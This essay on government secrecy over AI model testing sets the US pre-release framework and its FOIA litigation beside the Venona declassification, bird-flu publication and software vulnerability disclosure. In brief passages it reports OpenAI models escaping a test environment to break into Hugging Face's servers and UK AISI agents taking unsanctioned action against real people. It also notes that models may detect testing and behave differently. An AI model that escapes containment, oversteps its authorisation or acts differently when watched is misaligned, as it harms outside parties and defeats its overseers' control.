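On 3 August an unnamed White House official told reporters that the framework was finished but would not describe its contents. Protect Democracy's *Complaint* (2026) quotes the official as adding that things being unclassified "doesn't mean we are going to broadcast them to everyone". The next day, Axios' *White House plans to keep AI framework under wraps* (2026) reported that the White House did not plan to release the document. Officials were going over it in meetings with companies, and companies they had not invited knew nothing of its contents. The order does not require publication.

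Outsiders are therefore unsure about basic points. *The Many Open Questions* (Conner, 2026) lists several, including which models the framework covers, who has seen it, and whether it prevents companies from sharing models with foreign governments. In September, The Information's *Confusion Reigns Over White House's AI Whitelist* said a place among the trusted partners might be "one of the hottest tickets in corporate America".

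Protect Democracy, a non-profit group that campaigns against authoritarian government, filed FOIA requests with four agencies on 7 August and sued them on 1 September. The group wanted to know what the framework contains, which companies take part and what legal authority it rests on (Allen, 2026, *Uncovering the Trump administration's secret rules for AI model release*). It also asked about GOLD EAGLE, a government clearinghouse for software flaws set up under the same order. The group told the court that it was not seeking classified information or the secret benchmarks and thresholds.

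The White House Office of Science and Technology Policy, one of the four defendants, quickly gave the first response, producing 132 pages by 15 September. *Secret US AI evaluation framework has been partly revealed* (Marcus, 2026) includes images of the first twenty. Gary Marcus, a cognitive scientist and frequent critic of the AI industry, wrote that officials had redacted nearly everything of interest. He could learn little except that the office's director, Michael Kratsios, and the US chief technology officer, Ethan Klein, had taken part in the correspondence. He does not say how many pages were readable.

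That same day the two sides filed a joint report in which Protect Democracy narrowed its request to four categories of record. According to The Information's *Trump Administration Refuses to Release Information on AI Testing Framework*, the government agreed to a deal with the group in September but then declined to produce the key documents. The Office of the National Cyber Director, which Cairncross heads, sent the refusal in a letter on 30 October. Bot Mutiny's *White House Withholds All 30 Records on Its AI Pre-Release Review Framework* (2026) summarises the letter and its index, which describes each record and the exemption claimed for it. The office found 30 records totalling 60 pages and withheld them all.

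| Record | Pages | Date | Ground for withholding |
|---|---|---|---|
| "Voluntary AI Framework for Covered Models" | 7 | 31 July 2026 | National security; a cybersecurity statute; privileged communications |
| Draft executive order on AI security | 7 | 24 May 2026 | Privileged communications |
| 28 messages telling AI companies which trusted partners could have a model early | 46 | 25 June to 17 September 2026 | National security; the same statute; confidential business information |

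The first message about trusted partners in the index predates the framework by five weeks, so the government was already choosing who could use certain models before it had finished writing the rules. The index lists only one record on the legal authority for the framework, a draft of an executive order written nine days before the president signed Executive Order 14409. It lists no records on the terms for joining GOLD EAGLE.

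The national security claim is hard to reconcile with FOIA, because the law's national security exemption applies only to properly classified information and the White House official referred to the framework in August as unclassified. The official may have spoken imprecisely, or someone may have classified the document afterwards. Executive Order 13526 lets an agency classify a record after receiving a request for it, but only document by document and under the direction of a senior official. The letter does not show which explanation is right. The office wrote that disclosure "reasonably could be expected to cause grave damage to national security", a phrase that does not match the order's wording for any of its three classification levels.

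The office also maintained that it could not separate out and release any part of any record. NSA at first withheld the Venona records in full too. A seven-page set of procedures for dealing with private companies seems at least as likely as the Venona records to contain some unclassified material. As of 6 November, Bot Mutiny had found no court ruling on the government's claims.

### The action against two Anthropic models

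The government can get a model withdrawn without a voluntary framework. On 12 June, ten days after the president signed the order, the Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security, which administers export controls, issued a directive to Anthropic. According to Protect Democracy, the company had ninety minutes to comply and suspended access worldwide to Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5. The group adds that the government had never before used this export-control authority to restrict access to an AI model. Mythos 5 returned at first only for trusted partners, and the government did not disclose their names or the criteria for selecting them. The bureau lifted the controls on both models on 30 June.

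Very little evidence for the action seems to be public. In July, the Congressional Research Service described the case as the suspension of a model "showing advanced cyber capabilities" but cited no test result. Protect Democracy's account mentions no published finding either. The closest public evidence is CAISI's score for Mythos Preview in the GLM-5.2 report, but that is a different version of the model, and the report appeared after the controls had ended.

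Outsiders therefore cannot tell whether the directive was a sensible response to an alarming result or an overreaction. They also cannot tell what changed in eighteen days. Anthropic may have improved its safeguards, or officials may have looked again at the evidence. A short public statement that described what the model could do but left out the methods would have let people judge between these possibilities.

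### What companies keep back

Companies also keep some things secret without being told to by the government. Before the directive, Anthropic held back a full public release of Mythos and gave a limited group of organisations access so that they could look for security flaws. A company that restricts a model in this way may still publish what the model can do. Z.ai, by contrast, released GLM-5.2 to everyone along with its scores on coding tests, but reported nothing on hacking, resistance to hijacking or safeguards. It may never have run such tests. CAISI's report covered these areas, but if CAISI stops publishing, nobody is obliged to do the same for later models.

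Developers also share models with the government voluntarily and in confidence, so officials may hold results that they could not publish without a company's consent. The two kinds of secrecy can merge. For example, the government defends withholding the messages about trusted partners partly by saying that it took the names from confidential customer lists that companies had submitted.

Companies sometimes disclose a great deal. In July 2026, OpenAI models undergoing internal testing escaped their test environment and broke into the servers of Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. On 26 August, OpenAI published a 37-page technical report on how this happened and why its safeguards failed. The independent evaluators METR and Redwood Research, which OpenAI had invited to investigate, published their own analysis the same day.

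### The government's reasons and the critics' case

The government has said more about the aims of its policy than about the reasons for its secrecy. The White House's *President Donald J. Trump Promotes Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026) presents the June order as a way to strengthen cybersecurity and keep the United States the "global leader in AI innovation". In November the White House told AP that the president would ensure "continued U.S. leadership on SI", short for super intelligence, the president's preferred term for AI. The government's most specific defence of secrecy is the October letter, which it had to write because of a lawsuit. The letter covers the framework and the trusted partners, but not CAISI's reports.

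Protect Democracy argues that secret rules disable the usual checks on government. Congress cannot oversee a programme whose terms it has not seen, and courts cannot review actions they cannot identify. A company the government excludes cannot find out why, and the public cannot tell whether officials chose the trusted partners on merit or as a favour. The group also argues that the information becomes outdated within weeks because developers release new models so often. The Venona telegrams were just as useful to historians after Tree's eighteen-month wait for a reply, but after a similar delay, many generations of models might already have gone through the process the framework describes.

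The group also makes a safety argument. After the Hugging Face break-in, outside evaluators were working out how to test for similar behaviour, but they could not know whether the government's review already covered it. They might duplicate the government's work, or each side might assume the other was doing it. Solving this problem would take more disclosure than the lawsuit seeks, because the evaluators would also need to know something about the classified tests.

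Budd makes a different argument, which may carry more weight with this administration. He supports NSA's part in the testing and accepts that foreign theft of technology is a real danger. But he wants CAISI to publish its findings "to the extent possible" because they help American developers improve their models and help businesses avoid insecure Chinese ones. Protect Democracy wants the rules but has not asked for the test results. Budd does not mention the framework, which did not yet exist when he wrote, and neither he nor Protect Democracy asks for the classified benchmarks.

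### What Britain still publishes

Britain's AI Security Institute (UK AISI), which has about eight times CAISI's budget, tests many of the same models and still publishes findings about them. In June 2026, Hackenburg and colleagues from the institute and the University of Oxford reported in *AI systems out-persuade expert humans* that AI had out-persuaded debate champions and was nearly three times as effective as professional canvassers at raising real donations. Fraudsters and propagandists would value the same ability.

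UK AISI has also kept publishing about hacking. *Import AI 465* (Clark, 2026) describes the institute's first public analysis of how far open-weight models trail the best closed models at hacking, which found that the gap had shrunk during the year. The institute has also reported a failure of its own. During a routine hacking test, AI agents took "sustained, unsanctioned action directed at real people and organisations". The institute published its findings and its response, though a government body could easily have called such an incident too sensitive to disclose.

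The Kimi K3 report shows that two governments can test a model for hacking ability and tell the public within days how dangerous it is. British practice does not prove that publication is safe, however, and UK AISI probably keeps some results to itself. With Venona, Washington was ready to publish but waited for London's approval. Britain may now depend on Washington, because UK AISI needs access to American models to test them before release. Conner asks whether the unpublished framework restricts what companies may share with foreign governments. If it does, UK AISI could lose early access to those models and would have less to report.

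## Protecting sources and methods

NSA's only stated reason for keeping all of Venona's raw traffic secret in 1995 was the need to protect sources and methods. Officials cite this reason more often than they explain it. The argument behind it has three premises:

1. The adversary does not know about the source or method.
2. Disclosure would tell him.
3. His response would cost more than the disclosure is worth.

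All three have to hold, and a rough formula shows how they fit together. Let *L* be the loss if the adversary learns of the method and responds, *B* the benefit of disclosure, *q*₀ the chance that he knows already, and *q*₁ the chance that he will know after disclosure. On this argument, secrecy is worth keeping if

(*q*₁ − *q*₀) × *L* > *B*.

If there is a 90 percent chance that an adversary already knows a secret, disclosing it can raise that chance by at most 10 percentage points, so the expected loss is at most a tenth of *L*, the loss if he learns it. An adversary can also know that a programme exists without knowing what it has found, so he may already know what is in one record but not another.

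### What Weisband and Philby told Moscow

Moscow received its first warnings before the Americans had read any KGB telegrams. In the spring of 1944 Lauchlin Currie, an aide to President Roosevelt, told his Soviet contacts that American codebreakers were close to success. On 1 May Moscow changed how its clerks marked a message's starting point on the pad. According to Coldspur's *Inkblots and Bullet Holes*, an independent historian's study of the programme, the new marker instead helped the analysts at Arlington Hall. In August Kim Philby, then working in London, reported that fifteen people at Bletchley Park, Britain's wartime code-breaking centre, were studying Soviet ciphers, but Moscow does not seem to have been much concerned.

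William Weisband could tell Moscow far more. He had probably worked for Soviet intelligence since the 1930s, and in 1941 and 1942 he collected secrets from an aircraft worker in California. The Army then drafted him and, in late 1944, assigned him to Arlington Hall as a linguist. Benson thinks Weisband joined the Russian section around January 1945, shortly after the analysts established that some pads contained duplicate pages.

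Colleagues remembered Weisband as friendly and nosy. He stood behind Meredith Gardner in December 1946 as Gardner worked out the list of atomic scientists. He asked the section chief's secretary to show him anything interesting that crossed her desk. In 1947 Ray VanHouten, a senior analyst, gave briefings on which Soviet systems the section had broken, and Weisband would come up afterwards and ask how the analysts had solved the overlapping messages. VanHouten thought he was rather slow to understand. Weisband also helped run the practice exercise that taught new analysts how to attack Venona messages.

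No American record shows what Weisband passed on, and he never confessed. But a Soviet memorandum of February 1948 credits him with supplying valuable documents on American efforts to break Soviet ciphers for a year, and says countermeasures had already reduced the Americans' success. During 1948 the other major Soviet systems that the Americans and British had broken went silent. A US Navy study that October found no clear evidence of a leak, and Cecil Phillips, who reviewed the losses for Benson's history, accepted that nobody could attribute any one change to Weisband with certainty. Still, the Soviet memorandum makes it much harder to believe that the losses were unrelated to his spying.

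The FBI questioned Weisband in May 1950, after the aircraft worker had identified him. He went to prison for a year for contempt of court, but prosecutors never charged him with espionage. Oliver Kirby, who had run the Russian section, told Benson that NSA's immediate predecessor, the Armed Forces Security Agency, wanted to limit public exposure of the case. Kirby also described what a trial might have led to, but NSA has blacked out that passage. Moscow already knew what Weisband had seen, but a trial could have informed other governments and shown Moscow how much the Americans had worked out about him.

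Philby arrived in Washington in October 1949 as the British Secret Service's liaison with the FBI and the CIA. Weisband had been able to describe how the analysts worked, but Philby could read their translations. From April 1950, GCHQ's representative at Arlington Hall sent a numbered series of reports with new translations attached. Philby had access to at least the first 29, the last dated 1 June 1951.

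These reports let Philby follow the search for HOMER, a spy who had given the KGB British telegrams from Washington. HOMER was Donald Maclean. Philby warned him, and in late May 1951 Maclean fled with Guy Burgess, another Soviet agent in the British foreign service. Philby also had reason to worry about himself, because the analysts had tentatively read the name "KIM" in a telegram Moscow sent to London in September 1945. London recalled Philby in June.

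These losses show why a live source needs more protection than a stock of old messages. The systems that went silent in 1948 carried current traffic, so the Americans lost whatever they would have learned from later messages. Moscow could not cut off Venona in the same way, because the Americans already had the telegrams. It could only protect the people who appeared in them, as it did with Maclean.

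### What Moscow could still not know

Philby's access ended in June 1951, but the analysts kept working for another 29 years. Until the early 1950s they had worked almost entirely on the codebook that the KGB introduced in late 1943. In December 1953 Phillips and Samuel Chew broke into messages that used the previous codebook, which opened up the New York telegrams of 1942 and 1943. The analysts also broke into the traffic of Soviet military and naval intelligence. Neither Weisband nor Philby could have reported these later breaks.

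Moscow also could not tell how fully the analysts had read a given message. GCHQ first issued a translation of one telegram to London, about protecting a "valuable" network of agents, in October 1952, and eight more versions followed. The identifications came gradually too. The analysts seem to have first recovered STANLEY, Philby's covername, in September 1951, three months after his recall, and Gardner was still asking who STANLEY was in October 1955. Benson estimates that by mid-1952 the Americans had identified, or confirmed from the traffic, about 65 Americans working for the KGB.

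Moscow knew more about the decoding of messages from New York, the most productive KGB office. Benson counted 291 New York translations in one set issued up to July 1952. His figures imply that at least seven in ten existed by July 1951, so Philby could have seen most of them. The analysts had found about 419 covernames in the New York traffic by November 1951, and only about 60 more by November 1955.

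Moscow could have narrowed the range further on its own. If its cipher centre had kept printing records, it could have worked out which telegrams shared a page and were therefore at risk, but not which of those the Americans had intercepted, matched and read. A cautious officer would have assumed that the Americans had read them all. After 1951, secrecy therefore kept Moscow from learning which of these telegrams had really been read. This was valuable while the agents were still working, because an officer who wrongly thought an agent was safe might go on using him.

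The FBI made a similar argument in an internal memo of 1956, which History News Network describes. One of the bureau's reasons for keeping the decrypts out of the Rosenbergs' 1951 trial was that disclosure could help the Russians limit the damage to their networks. History News Network considers this fear largely unwarranted. Philby had been receiving translations for about a year when the trial began, so Moscow had already had time to limit the damage in the cases he knew about. The argument was stronger for messages that analysts had not yet read.

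### The case for secrecy after 1980

By the time NSA closed Venona, Moscow already knew the main facts, but there was still a case for secrecy. NSA's *Classification Guide for SIGINT Material Dating from 16 August 1945-31 December 1967* (2012), a Top Secret document that became public in 2014, makes that case in general terms. SIGINT is signals intelligence, the interception and reading of communications. The guide keeps many details secret for 75 years on the ground that NSA still uses the sources and methods it used before 1968. The guide says targets "simply do not appreciate how well their signals are currently being exploited" and would take precautions if they learned of these sources and methods. It protects even the number of messages that NSA decrypted from a particular target.

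NSA could have made much the same case in 1980. Any government can misuse one-time pads, and a government that read about Venona might check its own pads for duplicates. The techniques for finding two matching pages among hundreds of thousands of messages could also have been useful against other targets.

The basic idea was already public, however. David Martin's book described the duplicate pads in 1980, and the British journalist Chapman Pincher explained the mistake in *Too Secret Too Long* in 1984. NSA explained it too when it released the translations. How the analysts did the work in practice remained secret. The public version of Benson's history has a photograph of Richard Leibler with a caption crediting him with a new approach to Venona cryptanalysis, but NSA has removed the description of that approach. It is reasonable to protect such methods by withholding technical papers,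 but an English translation contains almost nothing about them.

A better reason for withholding some translations was that they referred to agents who had not been identified. Many covernames were still unidentified in 1995, although Benson thought only a few of them looked like major spies. An agent who was 25 in 1944 would have been 61 in 1980 and might still have held a senior post. Investigators would have wanted to question such a person before he knew what evidence they had.

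Weisband may have been a late identification of this kind. In a June 1943 telegram, the KGB in New York arranged to meet an agent called ZVENO in London. ZVENO had just taken an Italian course at a place in Virginia whose name ended in "-INGTON", and he expected to sail in July. The analysts issued their best translation in 1979. Benson later found that the details closely fitted Weisband's Army record, though he rated the match only as "possibly". Weisband had died in 1967. Analysts could still find leads in the messages after decades of work, but the people identified were increasingly likely to be dead.

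British methods also needed some protection. GCHQ had issued the formal versions of many translations, and a British radio service had intercepted the London telegrams of September 1945, weeks after the end of the war in which Britain and the Soviet Union had been allies. But some of what the agencies withheld was trivial. Early in 1996, NSA noted that GCHQ's serial numbers on the translations no longer needed protection and planned to restore them to pages it had already released.

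Publication would also have confirmed how much the Americans had learned. Moscow could have compared the translations with its own copies of the telegrams and seen which agents the Americans had missed. That would have mattered in 1981 if any of those agents were still active or could lead investigators to others. It would have mattered less each year, and hardly at all for the messages about Fuchs or the Rosenbergs, whom the courts had convicted three decades earlier. Protecting sources and methods justified a few more years of secrecy for the messages with promising unidentified covernames, but not keeping the whole collection secret until 1995.

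Crowell took a more generous view of the delay. He said at the release ceremony that he had always expected the story to become public once the need to protect the sources and methods had diminished, and that it now had. He did not say why it had diminished. The obvious explanation is the end of the Soviet Union, since the method was no less useful in 1995 than in 1980.

### How NSA divided the records

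Once NSA decided to consider a release, it separated Venona's results from the evidence of how analysts had obtained them. The table combines Crowell's September 1994 memo with the briefing NSA prepared in May 1995.

| Records | NSA's plan |
|---|---|
| Raw traffic | Withhold completely |
| Decrypts, the messages as recovered before translation | Withhold completely |
| Translations | Release almost entirely |
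| Benson and Phillips's history and its source notes | Review separately; much of the second volume, mainly translations, looked releasable |
| Worksheets, technical studies, codebooks and other agencies' reports | Review separately; some might be releasable |

According to the staff paper that NSA prepared for the 1994 decision, the records to be withheld completely would reveal the analysts' methods and successes. One possible reason for withholding a decrypt while publishing its translation is that subtracting the decrypt's code digits from the digits sent gives the key, as in the invented message from earlier. Repeating this for the whole collection would recover the key pages and show where each had been used twice, revealing all the matches the analysts found. An English translation does not allow this, because it does not determine the exact Russian words or their code numbers. A Russian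 text comes much closer to allowing it, since someone with the codebook can turn the words back into digits.

This explains why the rule exists but does less to justify it. The Russian government presumably has its own copies of the telegrams and could reconstruct many of the matches itself. It can also see which passages the analysts could not read, because the published translations mark the gaps. The rule therefore mainly keeps technical detail from other governments and the public.

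NSA applied the same distinction within the translations. According to a memo of October 1995, it meant to release only the final version of each message, because a series of versions would show how the analysts recovered more and more groups. Some pages did not fit this rule. Several had handwritten corrections, and one message from May 1942 came with two versions of its second part, a barely readable one from 1966 and a fuller one from 1969. NSA released these pages anyway, after an official advised that they showed the analysts' progress but not how they had made it.

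NSA has continued to withhold the raw traffic. The journalist M Best requested the original messages, including those the analysts never solved, and the decrypted Russian texts, hoping that amateur codebreakers might solve more of the messages. As MuckRock reported in February 2017, NSA refused and said the records were still Top Secret. Best then asked for a declassification review, and eight months later NSA refused again, saying that release might reveal its "functions and activities". Best saw some sense in protecting the intercepts but not the Russian texts, which contain the same information as the translations on NSA's website.

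No decision on the raw traffic seems to have been published since then. Coldspur, writing after December 2025, says that NSA and GCHQ still treat the methods as highly confidential. A new request might have a better chance than Best's. The 2012 guide, which covers material from August 1945 through 1967, generally protects sources and methods for 75 years from the date of the material. If NSA counts from the date of the message, the period ended in 2023 for the last Venona intercepts, which date from 1948. For an analyst's worksheet from 1967, it would not end until 2042.

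The withheld papers could settle at least one dispute about the methods. Benson and Phillips wrote that no captured KGB codebook contributed to the fundamental discoveries or to the decryptions up to 1952. Coldspur doubts this, partly because the FBI agent Robert Lamphere recalled seeing a charred codebook in Gardner's office. Benson's own history lends some support to that doubt, reporting that Gardner took an interest in a half-burned codebook in 1949 and that it must have been "of some help" in working out meanings. The two accounts may differ only about how much help counts as a contribution, but nobody outside the agencies can check without the worksheets.

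### What counts as a method in an AI test

AI tests also use methods that can lose their value once they become public, the most familiar being the test items. Developers train models on enormous amounts of text from the internet. If that text includes a test's questions and answers, a later model may reproduce the answers from memory, and its score will no longer measure its ability. This can happen by accident, or because a developer deliberately trains on the questions to get a good score. Realistic simulated networks and expert biology questions are expensive to replace, so testers have good reason to keep them private. A model trained on detailed descriptions of tests might also learn to recognise when it is being tested and behave differently.

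Elicitation techniques are harder to judge because disclosing them can help both people who want to misuse a model and developers who want to make it safer. Suppose testers find a prompt that gets a model to drop its refusals. If they publish it, people can copy it to misuse the model, but if they tell the developer, it can train the model to resist the prompt. In signals intelligence, secrecy is meant to stop the other side from fixing its weaknesses, whereas these tests are done so that the developer can fix them. The sensible course is to tell the developer privately and publish the technique later, if at all. Other techniques, such as giving a model a scratchpad and more attempts, are common knowledge among developers and need little protection.

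Secret knowledge built into a test deserves the most protection. The National Nuclear Security Administration (NNSA), which maintains the US nuclear arsenal, has worked with Anthropic since 2024 to test what Anthropic's models know about nuclear weapons. In August 2025 Anthropic announced that the two had developed a classifier, a program that separates worrying conversations about nuclear weapons from harmless ones about topics like nuclear power and medicine. NNSA contributed a list of warning signs in a form it could share with Anthropic's staff. Anthropic reported that the classifier was 96 percent accurate in early tests but did not publish the list.

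A weapons designer would learn nothing from that accuracy figure, but could learn from the list which topics the government considers most sensitive. The marks on individual questions could be just as revealing. Suppose the answer to a test question is a secret design figure, and the testers publish the question and report that a public model answered it correctly. Anyone could then ask the model the same question and know that its answer was right.

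Tests of AI hacking ability can contain the same kind of secret. NSA helps design the government's classified benchmarks, and it also breaks into foreign networks. If its testers built a test network around a software flaw that NSA was exploiting, publishing that test would let NSA's targets fix the flaw. All three premises would then hold, as they did for the live Soviet systems before 1948.

### Whether a headline result reveals the method

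A headline result usually reveals very little about the test behind it. A score on 40 questions can take only 41 values, from 0 to 40, so it carries at most log₂ 41, or about 5.4 bits of information. (One bit is the answer to one yes-or-no question.) If each question has four possible answers, the answer key contains 80 bits, far more than a single score can reveal. A developer who could submit hundreds of slightly different models and see every score might gradually work out the key, but testers can prevent this by limiting the number of attempts. CAISI's report on GLM-5.2 shows that testers can publish scores while keeping some of the test items private.

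A result can reveal a method when the test is very narrow. If the NSA announced that a model had failed to find a flaw in a particular make of router, the manufacturer would learn that the router had one. Testers can usually avoid this by combining many items into one score and describing them in general terms. If they cannot, they have a good reason to withhold that result, but not to withhold every finding about hacking.

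NSA's division of the Venona records therefore suits AI tests quite well. The score and the testers' judgement correspond to the translations, while the items, prompts and detailed transcripts correspond to the raw traffic and worksheets. The separation is easier for an AI test, because a score does not reveal which questions the testers asked, whereas a translation showed Moscow which of its messages the Americans had read. The content of some findings could still be harmful, but that objection is not about methods.

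### What a rival can find out for himself

The agencies' secrecy about Venona kept real information from everyone outside the American and British governments, because nobody else could have repeated the work. A historian in 1985 would have needed the intercepts, the matched pages and a reconstructed codebook. Even Moscow, which had the original telegrams, could not tell which ones the Americans had read.

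A foreign intelligence service, by contrast, can test a released AI model itself. To learn how well the model hacks, the service can build simulated networks and have the model attack them. Some benchmarks, such as the science questions in GPQA, are public, so the service can run the same test and compare scores. If the model's weights are open, the service can also retrain it to remove its refusals, and the developer cannot prevent this. The service's results may differ from the government's, since it may be less skilled at drawing out the model's abilities or have less money for computing, but it does not need the government's permission or records.

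In the formula, *q*₀ is already high for a released model's abilities, at least for a capable state or a rival developer, so withholding the score hides little from them. It has more effect on people who cannot test the model themselves, such as the owners of small business networks, who might want to know what an attacker can now do.

The argument is stronger for models that rivals cannot use. These include models still in development, models open only to selected partners, and special versions without safeguards, such as the version of Claude Mythos Preview that CAISI scored. An outsider with ordinary access could not have reproduced that score. Rivals therefore learned something new about what was possible when it was published, and a rival developer might respond by investing more in hacking ability. But rivals could not learn from the score how to build such a model, and the harm to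 the United States was probably small. The government evidently accepted that harm, since it published the score. If a company plans to release a model within weeks, rivals will soon be able to run their own tests anyway.

Testing an AI model could raise the full Venona problem again if American intelligence had secretly obtained a copy of a foreign model that its developer had not released. Publishing even a single score would reveal to the developer that someone had a copy, and the developer could look for the leak and close it. The government would have good reason to keep the result secret for as long as its access lasted. The Chinese models in CAISI's published reports don't raise this problem, because their developers made them available to the public.

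## Findings that are dangerous in themselves

Agencies protect sources and methods to stop an adversary from closing off their access. They may also withhold a finding, however they obtained it, because readers could use it to hurt people. In *Information Hazards* (2011), the philosopher Nick Bostrom named this kind of risk an information hazard. His definition covers the spread of any true information that may "cause harm or enable some agent to cause harm".

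A data hazard comes from details that someone can use directly, such as the genetic sequence of a lethal pathogen or the blueprint for a hydrogen bomb. An idea hazard comes from a general idea without the details. For example, once one country had shown that a nuclear bomb was possible, others had more reason to think their own attempts would succeed. An attention hazard arises when someone points to a promising way of doing harm, even if every fact about it is already public. An attacker who knows which of the many possible methods experts fear most can skip much of the search.

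An editor can cut dangerous data from a report and leave the rest. Ideas are harder to remove, since the dangerous idea is often the report's main conclusion. Attention is even harder to control, because trying to suppress a subject can advertise it. Bostrom's example is Peter Wright's *Spycatcher*, a book he considers rather dull, which became a bestseller after Margaret Thatcher tried to ban it. *Spycatcher* discussed Venona by name, so the attempted ban probably introduced more people to Venona than the book would have on its own.

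### Why Venona was not this kind of secret

Bostrom's definition of an information hazard includes information that strengthens an enemy, so it covers the risk that Moscow would learn which of its agents the Americans had missed. But the translations gave an ordinary reader no new means of doing harm. They recorded whom Soviet officers had met, and what those officers had wanted to know, half a century earlier. Reading all 3,000 would teach someone a lot about espionage but bring them hardly any closer to building a bomb. Biology and computer security offer better evidence about how to handle findings that are dangerous in themselves.

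### The bird-flu papers of 2011–12

H5N1 bird flu rarely infects people and does not spread easily between them. In 2011 two teams funded by the National Institutes of Health (NIH), the US medical research agency, produced versions that spread through the air between ferrets, a common laboratory stand-in for people. Ron Fouchier of Erasmus Medical Center in Rotterdam submitted his paper to *Science*, and Yoshihiro Kawaoka of the University of Wisconsin submitted his to *Nature*. Until then scientists had been unsure whether the virus could spread this way among mammals. The papers were therefore a valuable warning of a possible pandemic, but they might also help someone start one.

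The government consulted the National Science Advisory Board for Biosecurity (NSABB), a committee of independent experts. According to NIH's *Press Statement on the NSABB Review of H5N1 Research* (2011), the board advised the authors and journals to publish the general conclusions but leave out the methods and other details that would let someone repeat the experiments. The advice was not binding. The board had never recommended such cuts before, and in 2005 it had supported open publication of research that reconstructed the 1918 pandemic virus.

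The board tried to remove the data hazard while keeping the warning. It did not try to contain the idea, and NIH said in its own press statement that H5N1 had more potential to spread among mammals than scientists had believed. The board did worry about attention, fearing that publishing the details would prompt more laboratories to work on the viruses and so make an accidental release more likely, according to Butler and Ledford in *Biosecurity Board Recommends Publication of Mutant-Flu Studies*.

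At the end of March 2012 the board reversed itself. In its *Findings and Recommendations* (2012), it unanimously supported publishing Kawaoka's revised paper in full, and voted 12 to 6 to publish Fouchier's data, methods and conclusions after some scientific corrections. The majority had several reasons:

- The papers seemed less dangerous than before. One author had explained that his virus spread through the air but killed ferrets only when researchers put it directly into the nose or windpipe. The majority concluded that neither paper showed how to make a virus that was both highly lethal and airborne.
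- The details seemed more useful. New evidence about how the virus was evolving in the wild suggested that laboratories monitoring flu could watch for the mutations in the papers.
- Other countries might cooperate less with the United States if it appeared to be withholding information that could protect their people.

The original plan had also run into a practical problem, because the journals' editors would consider cutting the papers only if flu researchers and health officials could still get the full details. The government set out to create a secure channel for sharing those details but had not found a way to do so by March. CIDRAP's *NIH rejects charge it slanted the H5N1 agenda for NSABB* reports that discussions led to the conclusion that such a channel could not be developed quickly, "if at all".

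The six dissenters thought Fouchier's paper would allow misuse in the near term, because his altered viruses seemed as harmful as the strain he had started from. They also doubted the paper's benefits, because they thought monitoring was too slow to catch a fast-spreading strain and laboratories might concentrate on the published mutations and miss more important natural ones. Both sides had read the same papers and heard the same classified briefing. In a later report, *Attributes of Highly Pathogenic Avian Influenza H5N1 Research* (2012), the board acknowledged that such assessments rest on "informed but subjective judgments".

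NIH's director and the health secretary accepted the majority's advice in April, *The Scientist* reported. *Nature* published Kawaoka's paper in May and *Science* published Fouchier's in June.

The case is weaker evidence for openness than it seems. The majority supported release because it had decided the details were less dangerous than it first thought, not because it was willing to release details it considered highly dangerous. It still wanted to leave out anything that would help someone make a virus both lethal and airborne. It also could not choose the compromise it had originally wanted, because nobody had built the private channel.

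The board's later report proposed four tests for deciding whether to restrict a flu finding:

1. The work produces a strain that spreads more easily or does more damage, and that could cause substantial harm.
2. The harm could come soon.
3. Vaccines, drugs or other countermeasures are missing or inadequate.
4. Misuse would take little extra information, and the necessary skills and materials are easy to obtain.

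A finding need not meet all four. The board also suggested that it might be right to delay publication until countermeasures were widely available.

The result of the fourth test can change from year to year. A published laboratory method that only a few specialists could follow in 2012 becomes more dangerous if an AI model can coach a novice through it. So anyone who assesses a biology finding now has to consider what current models could add to it.

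### Software flaws and the repair deadline

Computer security has a more settled practice for dangerous findings. A researcher who discovers a flaw reports it privately to the software's maintainers, gives them time to repair it, and then publishes. The usual limit has been 90 days, or about 45 days after a repair, whichever comes first. The wait keeps the details from attackers while users are unprotected. The deadline gives maintainers a reason to act, and publication lets other developers learn from the mistake.

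AI is shortening these periods. Anthropic's *Updating our coordinated vulnerability disclosure policy timelines* (2026) announced in November that the company would cut its limit from 90 days to 30 for serious flaws and 45 for the rest, starting with flaws it reports in January 2027. Anthropic says the old limit was based on the assumption that nobody else was likely to find the same flaw within months, but when one AI model can find a flaw, another is increasingly likely to find it too. Google's Project Zero, a team that hunts for software flaws, will move to 60 days in February 2027 and 30 days in January 2028, according to Arghire's *Google Project Zero Sets Course for 30-Day Disclosure Deadline* (2026).

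The risk of keeping a flaw secret depends heavily on how likely attackers are to rediscover it. In a hypothetical case where an attacker has a 0.1 percent chance each day of finding the flaw independently, the chance over 90 days is 1 − 0.999⁹⁰, or about 9 percent. If the daily chance rises to 1 percent, the risk is about 60 percent over 90 days and 26 percent over just 30. At that point, secrecy no longer protects users as it did and mostly keeps them from learning that they are exposed.

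Anthropic's *Coordinated vulnerability disclosure for Claude-discovered vulnerabilities* allows exceptions to its disclosure schedule. The company aims to disclose within seven days if attackers are already using a flaw, and it may give a maintainer who is making progress another 14 days. Once a fix is available, it generally waits 30 days before publishing full technical details so that users have time to install the fix.

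The approach works because a repair can remove the danger completely for anyone who installs it. Biological dangers can rarely be fixed so quickly. The biosecurity board judged in 2012 that the available countermeasures were inadequate for a widespread H5N1 emergency, so a 90-day delay would have achieved little.

### How Anthropic handled Mythos

In April 2026, Anthropic had to decide what to do with a model that could find such flaws in large numbers. The company reported in its announcement of *Project Glasswing* (2026) that the model, Claude Mythos Preview, had found thousands of serious flaws, including some in every major operating system and web browser. *Measuring LLMs' ability to develop exploits* (Cheng, Lucas and colleagues, 2026) explains that Anthropic was most concerned about the model's ability to turn flaws into attacks and combine them into complete break-ins.

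Anthropic limited access to the model to eleven outside organisations, including Apple, Google, Microsoft and the Linux Foundation, and more than 40 others that build or maintain critical software, so that they could repair their systems first. It also restricted information about the unrepaired flaws, but it published the finding that AI could now do this.

That announcement carried an idea hazard, since rival developers and hostile governments could learn from it what was possible. However, silence would probably not have delayed them much. Axios' *Anthropic holds Mythos model due to hacking risks* (2026) reported the same day that OpenAI was finalising a similar model for limited release. The announcement also gave software companies a reason to start checking their code.

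A May progress report, also titled *Project Glasswing* (Anthropic, 2026), describes the main test of the model on real software. Anthropic had Mythos Preview scan more than 1,000 open-source projects, whose code anyone can read. The model reported 23,019 possible flaws and rated 6,202 of them as high or critical in severity. Six independent security firms, and in a few cases Anthropic, then checked 1,752 of the serious ones. They confirmed that 1,587 (90.6 percent) were real and 1,094 (62.4 percent) were as serious as the model had estimated. From these results, Anthropic projected that the scan had found nearly 3,900 serious flaws. If the reviewers began with the most convincing reports, the true number would be lower.

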